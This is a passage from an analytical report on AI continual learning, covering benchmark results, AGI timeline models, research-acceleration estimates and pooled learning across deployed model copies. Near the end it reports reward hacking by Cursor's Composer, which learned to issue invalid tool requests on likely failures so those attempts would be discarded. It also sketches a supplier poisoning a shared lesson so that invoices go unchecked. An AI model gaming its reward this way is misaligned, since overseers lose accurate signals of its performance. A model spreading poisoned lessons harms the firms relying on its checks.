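These scores depend heavily on what the test lets a model remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with preserved reasoning. When the model did little reasoning before each move, the gap was wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%. As in Continual Learning Bench, the notes left out much of what the model had worked out. But 62.7% is far above the March scores, so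 better memory can't explain the whole rise.

The early scores probably also understated how well models could learn rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, made to follow the originals' logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, cleared every level of all five. Much of the original difficulty may therefore have come from seeing and reasoning about the grid.

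ARC-AGI-3 is unusual in having a human standard. About 500 members of the public played its games, and the standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. AI can now learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world with less experience than a typical person needs.

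An employee's learning has to last much longer than these games require. A person can finish one in about 20 minutes, its rules never change, and nothing learned in it is needed for the next. The games also rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so they don't test Byrnes's claim that a model with fixed weights can't master many new concepts that build on one another.

### Whether stronger models learn more

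Newer models clearly learn better within a session, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but the evidence on learning across tasks is mixed. In Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the larger Opus 4.7 (25.4% against 19.5%), and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro (16.4% against 6.2%). Having less left to learn might explain the smaller gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Opus 4.7, which started below Sonnet on four of the six tasks and above it only on programming.

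The explanation fits the machine-learning problems better. Experience raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.3 to about 78, still slightly below the 79.9 that Opus 5 reached without experience. Opus 5 may have been close to the best possible score, because some of the data contains noise that no solution could predict.

A model can also be too weak to learn much. Experience gave GPT-4o about 9% of the possible improvement, compared with 19% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 14% for Opus 4.7, according to our calculations from Guan and colleagues' results. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because many were too narrow to apply to a second task. Learning across tasks may therefore require a fairly capable model, but it may not improve steadily as models get stronger. Testing the newest models on Continual Learning Bench would help settle this, especially since they learn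 much better within a session than earlier models.

### Short tests, fixed weights and few people

Like Continual Learning Bench, the other tests are much shorter than a job, so they can't show whether early gains would last for months. The machine-learning series, for example, have only three to five problems each.

Every system in Continual Learning Bench, *Continual Learning Exam*, ContinualSkillBench and the machine-learning series had frozen weights, so the results show how well current agents use context and notes, but not whether changing the weights would work better. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a test for comparing such approaches. It checks whether a system can combine new facts with what it already knew, replace outdated beliefs and recognize gaps in its knowledge.

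Assessing threshold C requires a human learning curve, and only ARC-AGI-3 comes close to providing one. The team behind Continual Learning Bench is now measuring how people do on some of its tasks. If people given the same 40 database questions and feedback achieved a gain of about 44%, as Claude Code did, Claude Code would already match them on that task. If they achieved a gain of 80%, the difference would be the first measurement of the distance to threshold C, though only for one small part of one job.

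## How timeline models use continual learning

A timeline model is an explicit model that estimates when AI will reach a given level of capability. Forecasters can treat continual learning as a requirement, so that advanced AI arrives only after someone solves it, or as a result that automated AI researchers produce once they have taken over much of the work. They can also leave it out, on the assumption that trends in benchmark scores already capture it. Two forecasters who agree on how hard continual learning is can still publish dates that are years apart if they treat it differently in their models.

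### A requirement for advanced AI

Patel treats continual learning as a requirement. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Models could do many of the subtasks, but he didn't think they could work as employees without building up context. In a model of this kind, the date of advanced AI is the later of two dates:

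$$T_{\text{advanced}} = \max(T_{\text{learning}},\ T_{\text{other}})$$

Here $T_{\text{other}}$ is the date when everything else advanced AI requires is ready. Adding a requirement can delay advanced AI but can't make it arrive sooner. If continual learning and everything else each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2032, and the two dates are independent, the chance of advanced AI by 2032 is 25%.

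80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI, lists the lack of visible progress on continual learning among the reasons why AI timelines lengthened in 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted arrival of strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Many experts shortened their timelines again in February 2026 after trying new coding agents, although nobody had announced a solution to continual learning.

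The formula also shows why solving continual learning early might not help. Vladimir Nesov, who made the case for long contexts, has argued that continual learning by itself wouldn't bring AGI forward within 2026–2028. He thinks pretraining gives models broad but shallow abilities. Reinforcement learning gives them deep ones, such as the ability to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but only where developers have built tasks with automatic checks, and AGI would need that depth in every field. In his view, continual learning would help models fit into particular jobs, and the extra business might pay for larger training systems by 2028–2030, but it wouldn't provide the missing depth. Another participant in the discussion objected that continual learning should greatly increase the length of tasks AI can complete.

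Nesov made an exception for systems that run reinforcement learning on themselves to add new skills. Threshold C, learning any white-collar job as well as a human hire, would probably require something like that, so his argument is more convincing for thresholds A and B.

### A result of automated research

In *AI 2027*, continual learning does not cause any delay. It starts with weekly, then daily, fine-tuning runs, which Kokotajlo described in his comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. He called this early-2027 version "janky". More elegant and effective methods replace it around mid-2027.

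The first version of continual learning in the scenario is ordinary fine-tuning done more often, so it needs no new idea. The better methods arrive after AI has started speeding up research, and they are partly a result of that speedup.

Greenblatt put the steps in a similar order in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He sketched what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction to come true, though he gave it only about a 6% chance. In the sketch, AI fully automates AI research in February 2027 while still lagging in other fields. The automated researchers then quickly reduce how much data a model needs to become good at something new.

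### Left to the trend

METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the original trend, this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports a doubling about every three and a half months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when models will complete tasks that take a month or a year, without any reference to continual learning.

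A timeline forecast can safely leave out continual learning if the tasks it relies on require such learning, because AI systems that can't learn would score badly and the trend would already reflect that. Short software tasks mostly don't require it. When Greenblatt applies the same measure to engineering work inside AI companies, he compares AI with engineers who have the right skills but no special context on the task. Both are new to the task, so the comparison doesn't address Patel's complaint, which is about what happens after six months.

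The assumption becomes more reasonable as tasks get longer, since a three-month project requires learning something along the way. Long tasks are also the hardest to build tests for. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also left continual learning out of its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which it built after *AI 2027*. The model has three stages. The first extends METR's trend, with adjustments, until AI can do all of a company's coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the second stage, AI's "research taste", its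 skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

The model tracks two skills, coding and research taste. The forecasters account for continual learning only when they adjust the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo wrote that he was unimpressed by most supposed limits of current AI, but that continual learning and data efficiency seemed "especially plausible" as limits. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

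One of the model's parameters may also reflect assumptions about continual learning. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of task length is easier or harder than the last. If an agent learned as it worked, it might find a year-long project only a little harder than a month-long one, so its doublings would get easier. They would get harder if it kept forgetting what it had learned. Choosing a value for this parameter therefore partly means guessing about continual learning. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to see, but it still requires that guess.

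In 2026 the AI Futures Project also began to extrapolate AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. The speedup trend already reflects any AI weakness that slows programmers today. One of the group's forecasters made this point about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, but added that alignment could slow the trend later if it improved more slowly than technical skill. Slow progress in continual learning could have the same effect.

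### From 2032 to the end of 2028

In June 2025, Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differed by about four years, almost entirely because of the second role. Kokotajlo expected a superhuman coder by early 2028. He argued that research would then move so fast that advances that feel like they belong in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

From early 2028 to Patel's date in 2032 is about 4.5 years of research at the ordinary pace. If automated coding speeds up research fivefold, the same work takes

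$$\frac{4.5}{5} = 0.9 \text{ years}$$

and ends around the end of 2028. Kokotajlo didn't name a factor. Five is roughly the average speed-up that his dates require. Research could run at twice the ordinary pace for the first half of that period, for example, if it ran at eight times the pace for the second half.

More generally, if research would reach the goal at date $D$ without help, and a speed-up of $S$ begins at date $T$, the new date is

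$$A = T + \frac{D-T}{S}$$

The table sets $D$ to the middle of 2032 and varies the other two.

| Speed-up begins | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | late 2030 | late 2029 | late 2028 | early 2028 | mid-2027 |
| Early 2028 | early 2031 | mid-2030 | mid-2029 | end of 2028 | mid-2028 |
| Early 2029 | mid-2031 | late 2030 | early 2030 | late 2029 | mid-2029 |
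| Early 2030 | late 2031 | mid-2031 | late 2030 | mid-2030 | mid-2030 |

The first increases in speed save the most time. If the speed-up starts in early 2028, doubling the pace saves 27 months, while going from five times the original pace to ten saves only another five. Once the speed-up is large, the start date matters more. Delaying $T$ by a year delays the result by $1 - 1/S$ years, which is six months for a twofold speed-up and almost ten months for a fivefold one.

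Kokotajlo's own start date has moved both earlier and later. In the AI Futures Project's update, his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. With a fivefold speed-up, human-level learning would arrive in mid-2030 based on the late-2029 median, or in spring 2029 based on the mid-2028 one.

The calculation also assumes that all of the remaining work speeds up. If half of it kept its ordinary pace, the 4.5 years would shrink to 2.7 and the date would be late 2030. Some of the work probably can't be hurried. Patel's video-editor test takes six months, and a company would have to wait for the results before designing the next round. It could run many trials at once, but it could finish only one round in 0.9 years. However, a system might pass the threshold before anyone had confirmed it.

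Patel's 2032 forecast may already include some help from AI. If he assumed that AI would speed up research by 1.5 times, a fivefold speed-up would make research only 3.3 times as fast as he expected, and the date would be mid-2029.

### Automating research without learning on the job

Kokotajlo's sequence requires AI that can do research before it can learn as people do. Patel finds this "super implausible". He wrote in December 2025 that the automated researcher would have to solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century, while lacking a child's basic learning abilities.

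Greenblatt thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best humans' sample efficiency. He expects developers to make up for inefficient learning by building many practice environments, spending heavily on computing where feedback is scarce, and training on far more data than a person could take in. Developers can bear the expense because they have to teach each skill only once, and every copy of the AI then has it.

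His other reason is a calculation about computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs about $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs to reach about $10^{27}$ soon, equivalent to about 3,300 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best humans, with similar computing per lifetime, would be far beyond human level as soon as somebody trained it on that scale. Automating research requires less capability, so it should come before such an AI.

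AI research also suits a newcomer with good notes unusually well, because the code is all there to read and many experiments produce a score within hours. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, most agents finished about as well without earlier experience as with it. Patel's objection applies more strongly to research taste. Scientists learn which directions are worth a year's work from a small number of projects whose results arrive late and are hard to interpret, and models are bad at learning from that kind of feedback.

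### Patel's dilemma

In the same December 2025 essay, Patel argued that AI companies' spending on environments in which models practice office skills is evidence against short timelines. He wrote that this advance training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

Patel quoted Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to expert systems, an older kind of AI in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge as rules. Companies now pay doctors and PhDs for worked examples instead. The effort this takes had moved Millidge slightly towards longer timelines. Patel's other example is robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough. Robot makers have to collect data in a thousand homes because their software can't learn to pick up dishes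 the way a person would.

One reply is that companies are using clumsy methods to build an automated researcher, which will then find better methods. Patel answered that a model doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint to do AI research, so the companies must expect to need these skills for their own sake. But selling these skills could fund the research. A company that expected to automate research in 2028 would still want customers in 2026, and many of them do office work.

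Others reply that it is more efficient to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel agrees about browsers and other common tools, but thinks most of a job consists of skills specific to one company. Amodei answered that training environments are meant to make models generalize. The evidence for that was poor in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight or organizing an event, but it mostly didn't. 80,000 Hours attributed the improvement in agents around the end of the year to training on those tasks specifically.

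Patel also doubted that more reinforcement learning would get companies to an automated researcher. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. 80,000 Hours had relied on a related estimate by Ord, but later added that the data behind it were limited and came from early reasoning models. It also reported several researchers' objection that older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they were given to think, and that reinforcement learning had raised that limit to hours.

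The dilemma is a good argument against expecting human-level learning within a year or two by a direct route. It is a much weaker argument against Kokotajlo's view, which falls between the two options because it holds that models can't yet learn on the job but will soon automate research anyway. On that view, companies would keep buying practice environments until 2028.

### Faster coding and faster research

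The fivefold assumption is easier to dispute than the order of events. Most people at an AI company are not software engineers, as 80,000 Hours notes, so other work would soon hold the company back even if code were free and instant. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so some of AI's help only keeps progress from slowing. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts for reasons like these. In its December 2025 model, full coding automation arrives three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model, in large part because the project expected AI to speed up research less before then.

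Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, shows how a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped only with that half. Under a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. His central estimate is nearer 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same job and people now build things they wouldn't have bothered to code by hand. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

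Research also needs computing power to run experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

$$\text{research speed} = (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power})^{0.45}$$

With computing power unchanged, 2.83 times as much labor gives 1.77 times the research speed. The next table extends Kwa's reasoning to larger increases in code. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have estimated a coding speed-up of about 20 to 32 times when an Automated Coder arrives, so the middle rows describe that moment. In the last column, the speed-up starts in early 2028.

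| Increase in code | Researcher output | Research speed | Human-level learning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | mid-2030 |
| 20 times | 4.5 times | 2.3 times | early 2030 |
| 32 times | 5.7 times | 2.6 times | late 2029 |
| 350 times | 18.7 times | 5 times | end of 2028 |

By this arithmetic, an Automated Coder would bring Patel's date forward by about two and a half years, but not to 2028. A fivefold speed-up would require AI to multiply everything researchers do by about 19, including deciding which experiments to run. A system that could do this would be an automated researcher, which the AI Futures Model places a full stage after the coder.

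Growth in computing power can't fill the gap. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers' output rose 3.5 times, research would go 5.1 times as fast. Half of that speedup, in multiplicative terms, would come from the extra computing power. Patel had already assumed that the computing power behind the largest training runs would keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, so counting that growth again would exaggerate the change.

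The exponents are rough, and research on continual learning may depend less on computing power than AI research in general does. The four methods published between October 2025 and January 2026 used models of at most 14 billion weights, which are cheap for a large company to train. If labor's exponent were 0.8, a fivefold speed-up would take only 7.5 times as much labor. Computing power would matter more at the end, when researchers have to show that a method works in a frontier model. It would matter most if Khurram Javed is right that such a model must be trained from scratch.

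### What three companies have measured

The best outside evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

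Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

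If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of about 1.8. By Greenblatt's formula, that equals roughly 2.9 times as much labor, close to what Kwa had worked out from code in July. A fivefold speed-up would need more than six times that amount of labor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

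A twofold speed-up still matters, because it has already started. If all research on continual learning had doubled its pace from November 2026 onward, Patel's forecast would move from mid-2032 to autumn 2029. At 1.3 times the pace it would be spring 2031, and at 3 times it would be autumn 2028, slightly before Kokotajlo's date. The speed-up could also grow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and learning from vague feedback over months is not much like those tasks.

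OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures success on tasks rather than overall progress. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

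If a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks, and the agents' successes took none of her time, she would still have to do the 54% that agents fail, so she could get through at most 1.85 times as much work. Agents would have to complete 80% of the tasks to multiply her output by five, and about 95% to multiply it by 19, which a fivefold research speed-up requires. The agents' weakest skills limit her output most. If she spent half her time on monitoring and half on serving code, raising the agents' success at monitoring from 79% to 100% would raise the maximum only from 2.1 to 2.7 times. These limits are a little too strict, because agents can also run experiments that no person would have had time for.

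The agents use computing power too, and chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. It also repeated the company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to the start date in Kokotajlo's argument. A working automated researcher would make a fivefold speed-up much more believable than an Automated Coder would.

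Google DeepMind's experience is the least favorable to the fivefold assumption. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had been rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If continual learning research saw no speed-up anywhere, $S$ would be 1 and Patel's 2032 forecast would not change. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, but he didn't say how much it had sped them up.

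## Whether pooled learning across many copies would cause a sudden jump

Faster research is one way for AI to improve suddenly. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described another, which needs no further research once models can learn on the job. His argument has four premises:

1. Developers deploy copies of one model in many different jobs.
2. Each copy learns its job as a person would.
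3. The developer can combine what all the copies have learned in one model.
4. The combined model soon exceeds any human, even if nobody improves its algorithms.

Copies of an AI could pool what they learn on the job in a way that people can't. An accountant can train an assistant for years and still pass on only part of what she knows. Patel pictured a single AI that was in effect learning every job in the world, and he expected the value of AI models to jump once this was possible. He called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" because it would come from ordinary work across the economy and wouldn't require AI to design its own successors.

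### What Patel changed in December

By December 2025, Patel no longer expected "runaway gains" for the first company to get continual learning working. He thought rivals would work out roughly how the method worked from the product, copy it and improve on it slightly. He also expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would each learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Companies had expected earlier advantages, such as data from chatbot users, to compound, but these had done little to reduce competition.

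Patel had already said in June that a broken early version would come first and give plenty of warning. In December he considered what this would mean for competition and added the point about diminishing returns, but he cited no new experiments on pooled learning. He still expected experience on the job to be the main source of improvement once AI matched people. He also passed on Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might go out to work and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind", a central model that would train on them in batches. Patel wrote that if a complete solution appeared suddenly, it would be "game set match", a phrase he took from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. His June argument still applies to that case, which he now thinks is unlikely.

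The December essay also gives a reason why a steady rise in ability could still look like a jump. In white-collar work, the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value. Human workers vary enormously in ability, but copies of a model are about equally capable, so when one copy reaches the level of the best people, all the copies do.

### What 200 million hours would be worth

Suppose a developer has 100,000 copies in the same kind of job, each working 2,000 hours a year. Together they log

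$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 200 \text{ million hours}$$

which is 2,500 careers of 40 years. The combined model would gain less than this, because copies repeat one another's lessons and because many lessons apply to only one firm. Patel guessed that the returns might follow a power law in the number of copies. On that assumption, the useful experience available to each copy after a year is

$$E = H\left[(1-g)\,n^{\alpha} + g\,N^{\alpha}\right]$$

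Here $H$ is the 2,000 hours that one copy works, $n$ is the number of copies in its own firm, $N$ is the number in all firms, and $g$ is the share of lessons that apply elsewhere. The exponent $\alpha$ is lower when copies repeat more of each other's lessons. When $\alpha$ is 1, every copy's lessons are new. Doubling the number of lessons takes four times as many copies when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and sixteen times as many when it is 0.25. The table assumes 1,000 firms with 100 copies each.

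| Exponent $\alpha$ | All lessons apply elsewhere | 20% apply elsewhere | 5% apply elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million hours | 40 million | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 632,000 | 142,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.25 | 36,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |

Repetition matters more than confidential or local knowledge. With an exponent of 0.5 and only 20% of lessons applying elsewhere, each copy would still gain almost two careers' worth of experience in a year, which is hardly gradual. With an exponent of 0.25, it would gain about six years' worth. At that rate, a copy starting with no experience would overtake a colleague with 20 years' experience in about four years, which is fast but would give people time to notice.

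The exponent also affects competition. A rival with a tenth as many copies would have 10% as much shared experience if the exponent were 1, but 32% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.25. This fills a gap in Patel's December argument. Rivals can copy a method much more easily than the experience collected with it, but if lessons repeat a lot, they don't need to copy that experience. That repetition would both prevent a jump and keep the leader's advantage small.

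These figures assume that all the copies do the same kind of work. If the developer spread them over 100 occupations, each occupation would have only 1,000 copies. The combined model would know more occupations than any person does, but today's models already know more subjects than any person does and aren't superintelligent. To become better at law than the best lawyer, the model would need either many copies working in law or lessons from other jobs that carry over to law.

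In an experiment by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, shared lessons helped agents less when they repeated what the agents' own experience already covered. The experiment gave each of 20 simulated users a web-browsing agent and let the agents share written lessons. When an agent's own history contained nothing about the websites it was tested on, sharing raised its success rate by 4.1 percentage points. The gain fell to 1.3 points when its history covered about half of the websites, and disappeared when it covered nearly all of them. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) similarly found that, among groups of agents that work together, larger teams did not always do better in the long run, and smaller ones could beat them if their memory made old experience easier to reuse.

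### Thousands of lifetimes in one training run

Greenblatt compares a $10^{27}$-operation training run to 3,300 human lifetimes of $3\times10^{23}$ operations each. By this comparison, a jump would happen even without deployed copies if an algorithm learned as much from each experience as the best humans do and needed no more computing than a brain. The calculation also assumes that there are thousands of lifetimes' worth of different things to learn, and that further learning remains useful long after the first lifetime.

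In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt concluded that early systems would fail one of the two conditions, either learning less than people from each experience or needing more computing to learn as much. For the same reason, he doubted the speed of Patel's explosion, which would be slower if efficient learning took a lot of computing.

The amount of compute required matters for pooled learning too. If Greenblatt's lifetime means about 30 years, or a billion seconds, the brain performs about $3\times10^{14}$ operations a second. At that rate, learning from 200 million hours of work would take about $2\times10^{26}$ operations, a fifth of a training run. The next table shows what happens if a machine needs more operations than that.

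| Computing per hour of learning, compared with a brain | Lifetimes of learning in one training run | Training runs needed for 200 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3,300 | 0.2 |
| 100 times | 33 | 22 |
| 10,000 times | 0.3 | 2,200 |

If learning took 100 times as much computing as the brain uses, a developer would have enough computing to learn from only a small part of what its copies did, and would have to choose which part. Shortfalls in the two conditions also multiply. A system that learned a thirtieth as much as a human from each experience, and used 100 times the brain's computing to do it, would get about one human lifetime's worth of learning from a whole training run.

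Greenblatt argues against a jump partly because he sees the gap between AI and human learning as one of degree. Such a gap usually closes in steps, and each step produces a system that developers can sell and rivals can study. His argument would be circular if it rested only on how implausible a sudden superintelligence sounds. The calculation would support a jump if somebody found an algorithm that closed most of the gap at once, because the computing power to exploit it would already exist.

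### Combining what the copies learn

Companies already train single models across many separate devices through federated learning. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, explain that each device works out changes to the weights from its own data and sends only those changes to a central server, which combines them. The simplest way to combine them is to average:

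$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change that copy $i$ would make to the shared weights $\theta$. Averaging works well for lessons that most copies have learned. If only one copy in 100,000 has learned something, averaging shrinks its change to a hundred-thousandth of its original size. But if common lessons repeat across copies, rare ones are the main reason to deploy the hundred-thousandth copy. Averaging also handles conflicting lessons badly. If one channel's viewers love long jokes and another's leave during them, averaging produces medium-length jokes that suit neither audience.

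Pooling what many copies learn would also require more hardware. One full update to a model of 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would produce 14 petabytes. A developer that ran every copy in its own data centers could avoid sending this over the internet, but it would need a separate set of weights for each copy, whereas many users share one set today. Small sets of added weights would need much less hardware. Federated learning has mostly dealt with devices that all learn the same task. Soltoggio and colleagues note that researchers have only recently begun to tackle data that differ from place to place and change over time, which brings back the problem of forgetting.

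Written lessons make conflicts easier to handle, because a program can record when each lesson applies. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents explored separate copies of Minecraft and pooled their lessons every two game days. If two lessons conflicted, a language model first checked whether both could be true under different conditions, such as by day and by night. It also recorded when several agents had confirmed a lesson. The agents in these groups died less often and got further in the game than agents without any memory, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of sharing lessons from the benefit of having memory at all.

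More lessons can also make a shared memory worse. In one set of coding tests, Hu and colleagues added every new lesson to the pool, which grew to 462 entries. When they merged and revised lessons instead, the pool stayed at 40 entries, and agents using it scored 69 out of 100, compared with 63 for agents using the larger pool.

### Secrets, mistakes and sabotage

Customers may refuse to let a developer pool what its agents learn from them. A bank might share a way to spot a new kind of fraud, but a consulting firm wouldn't want its rivals' agents to use its methods for winning contracts. The lessons most useful to other firms will often be the ones a firm most wants to keep private. Federated learning leaves the original files with the customer, but a strategy can still spread to other firms' agents through the shared weights.

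Hu and colleagues tested agents that pooled general procedures, such as how to complete a booking, but kept each user's preferences in a private store. When agents could also see other users' preferences, labeled by user, average scores were lower with all four models tested, on both everyday services and coding. In some failures, an agent applied another user's preferences despite the labels and an instruction not to. In a law office, that mistake could disclose one client's business to another.

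Bad lessons do more damage in a pool because every copy receives them. When Hu and colleagues built lessons from agents' own attempts at tasks instead of from human demonstrations, the success rate fell by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without. The shared lessons were usually about the website being tested, so mistakes in them did more harm. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by convincing one firm's purchasing agent that the supplier's invoices never need checking. A careless developer would then pass that lesson on to every other purchasing agent.

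Developers can test lessons before releasing them. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users over six days. Each night the system proposed changes to a shared set of skills, ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and kept a change only if the new version did better. The paper concludes that the shared skills can't get worse over time. This is too strong, because a change could pass on that day's tasks and still harm performance on a task that comes up once a year.

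To guard against mistakes and sabotage, a developer could also wait until several copies had confirmed a lesson. But this would again hold back rare lessons. If only one copy in the fleet meets a certain situation each year, three confirmations take about three years.

### How soon a lesson reaches the other copies

Cursor, the company behind Cursor Tab, applies the same approach to Composer, its model for coding agents, and has reduced the delay between experience and release to about five hours. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates all of the model's weights. It then runs tests to check that nothing important has become worse, and releases the new version.

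In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code after this training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These improvements are small for a system that learns from so many people. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the comparison ran, so we can't calculate a yearly rate. They explain that the signal is noisy and that progress needs large batches of data, which suggests that the model learns very little from each interaction. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if every copy learned as efficiently as a person.

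Composer also learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding any attempt in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Both behaviors became part of the shared weights, so all users of those versions were exposed to them.

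Cursor still relies on other kinds of training for larger improvements. It attributes the gains in a later model, Composer 2.5, to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods. The new methods may include some learning from users, but the additional training and harder environments don't depend on it.

A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds of learning a year. It works because programmers usually react to an edit within an hour. A management consultant may have to wait a year to find out whether a reorganization worked. A hundred thousand copies could try many reorganizations at once and compare them, but they would all have to wait for the results before learning anything that depends on them. Pooled learning should therefore be fastest in jobs with quick feedback, where other training methods already work best.

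### DARPA's Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning program

DARPA began funding research on pooled learning in 2021, as its Lifelong Learning Machines program was ending. The new program, Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), was much smaller than CALO's parent program. It offered up to $1 million per project, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021). A team led by Vanderbilt University (2021) won one of these awards.

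Amani, Pahwa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Distributed Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Experience Sharing*, proved that if $N$ agents share what they learn about $M$ tasks, the number of attempts each agent needs is at most proportional to $M/N$. In theory, a hundred agents would each need about a hundredth as much practice as one agent alone. The proof assumes that the tasks have a simple mathematical structure, and agents need more attempts if the tasks are hard to tell apart.

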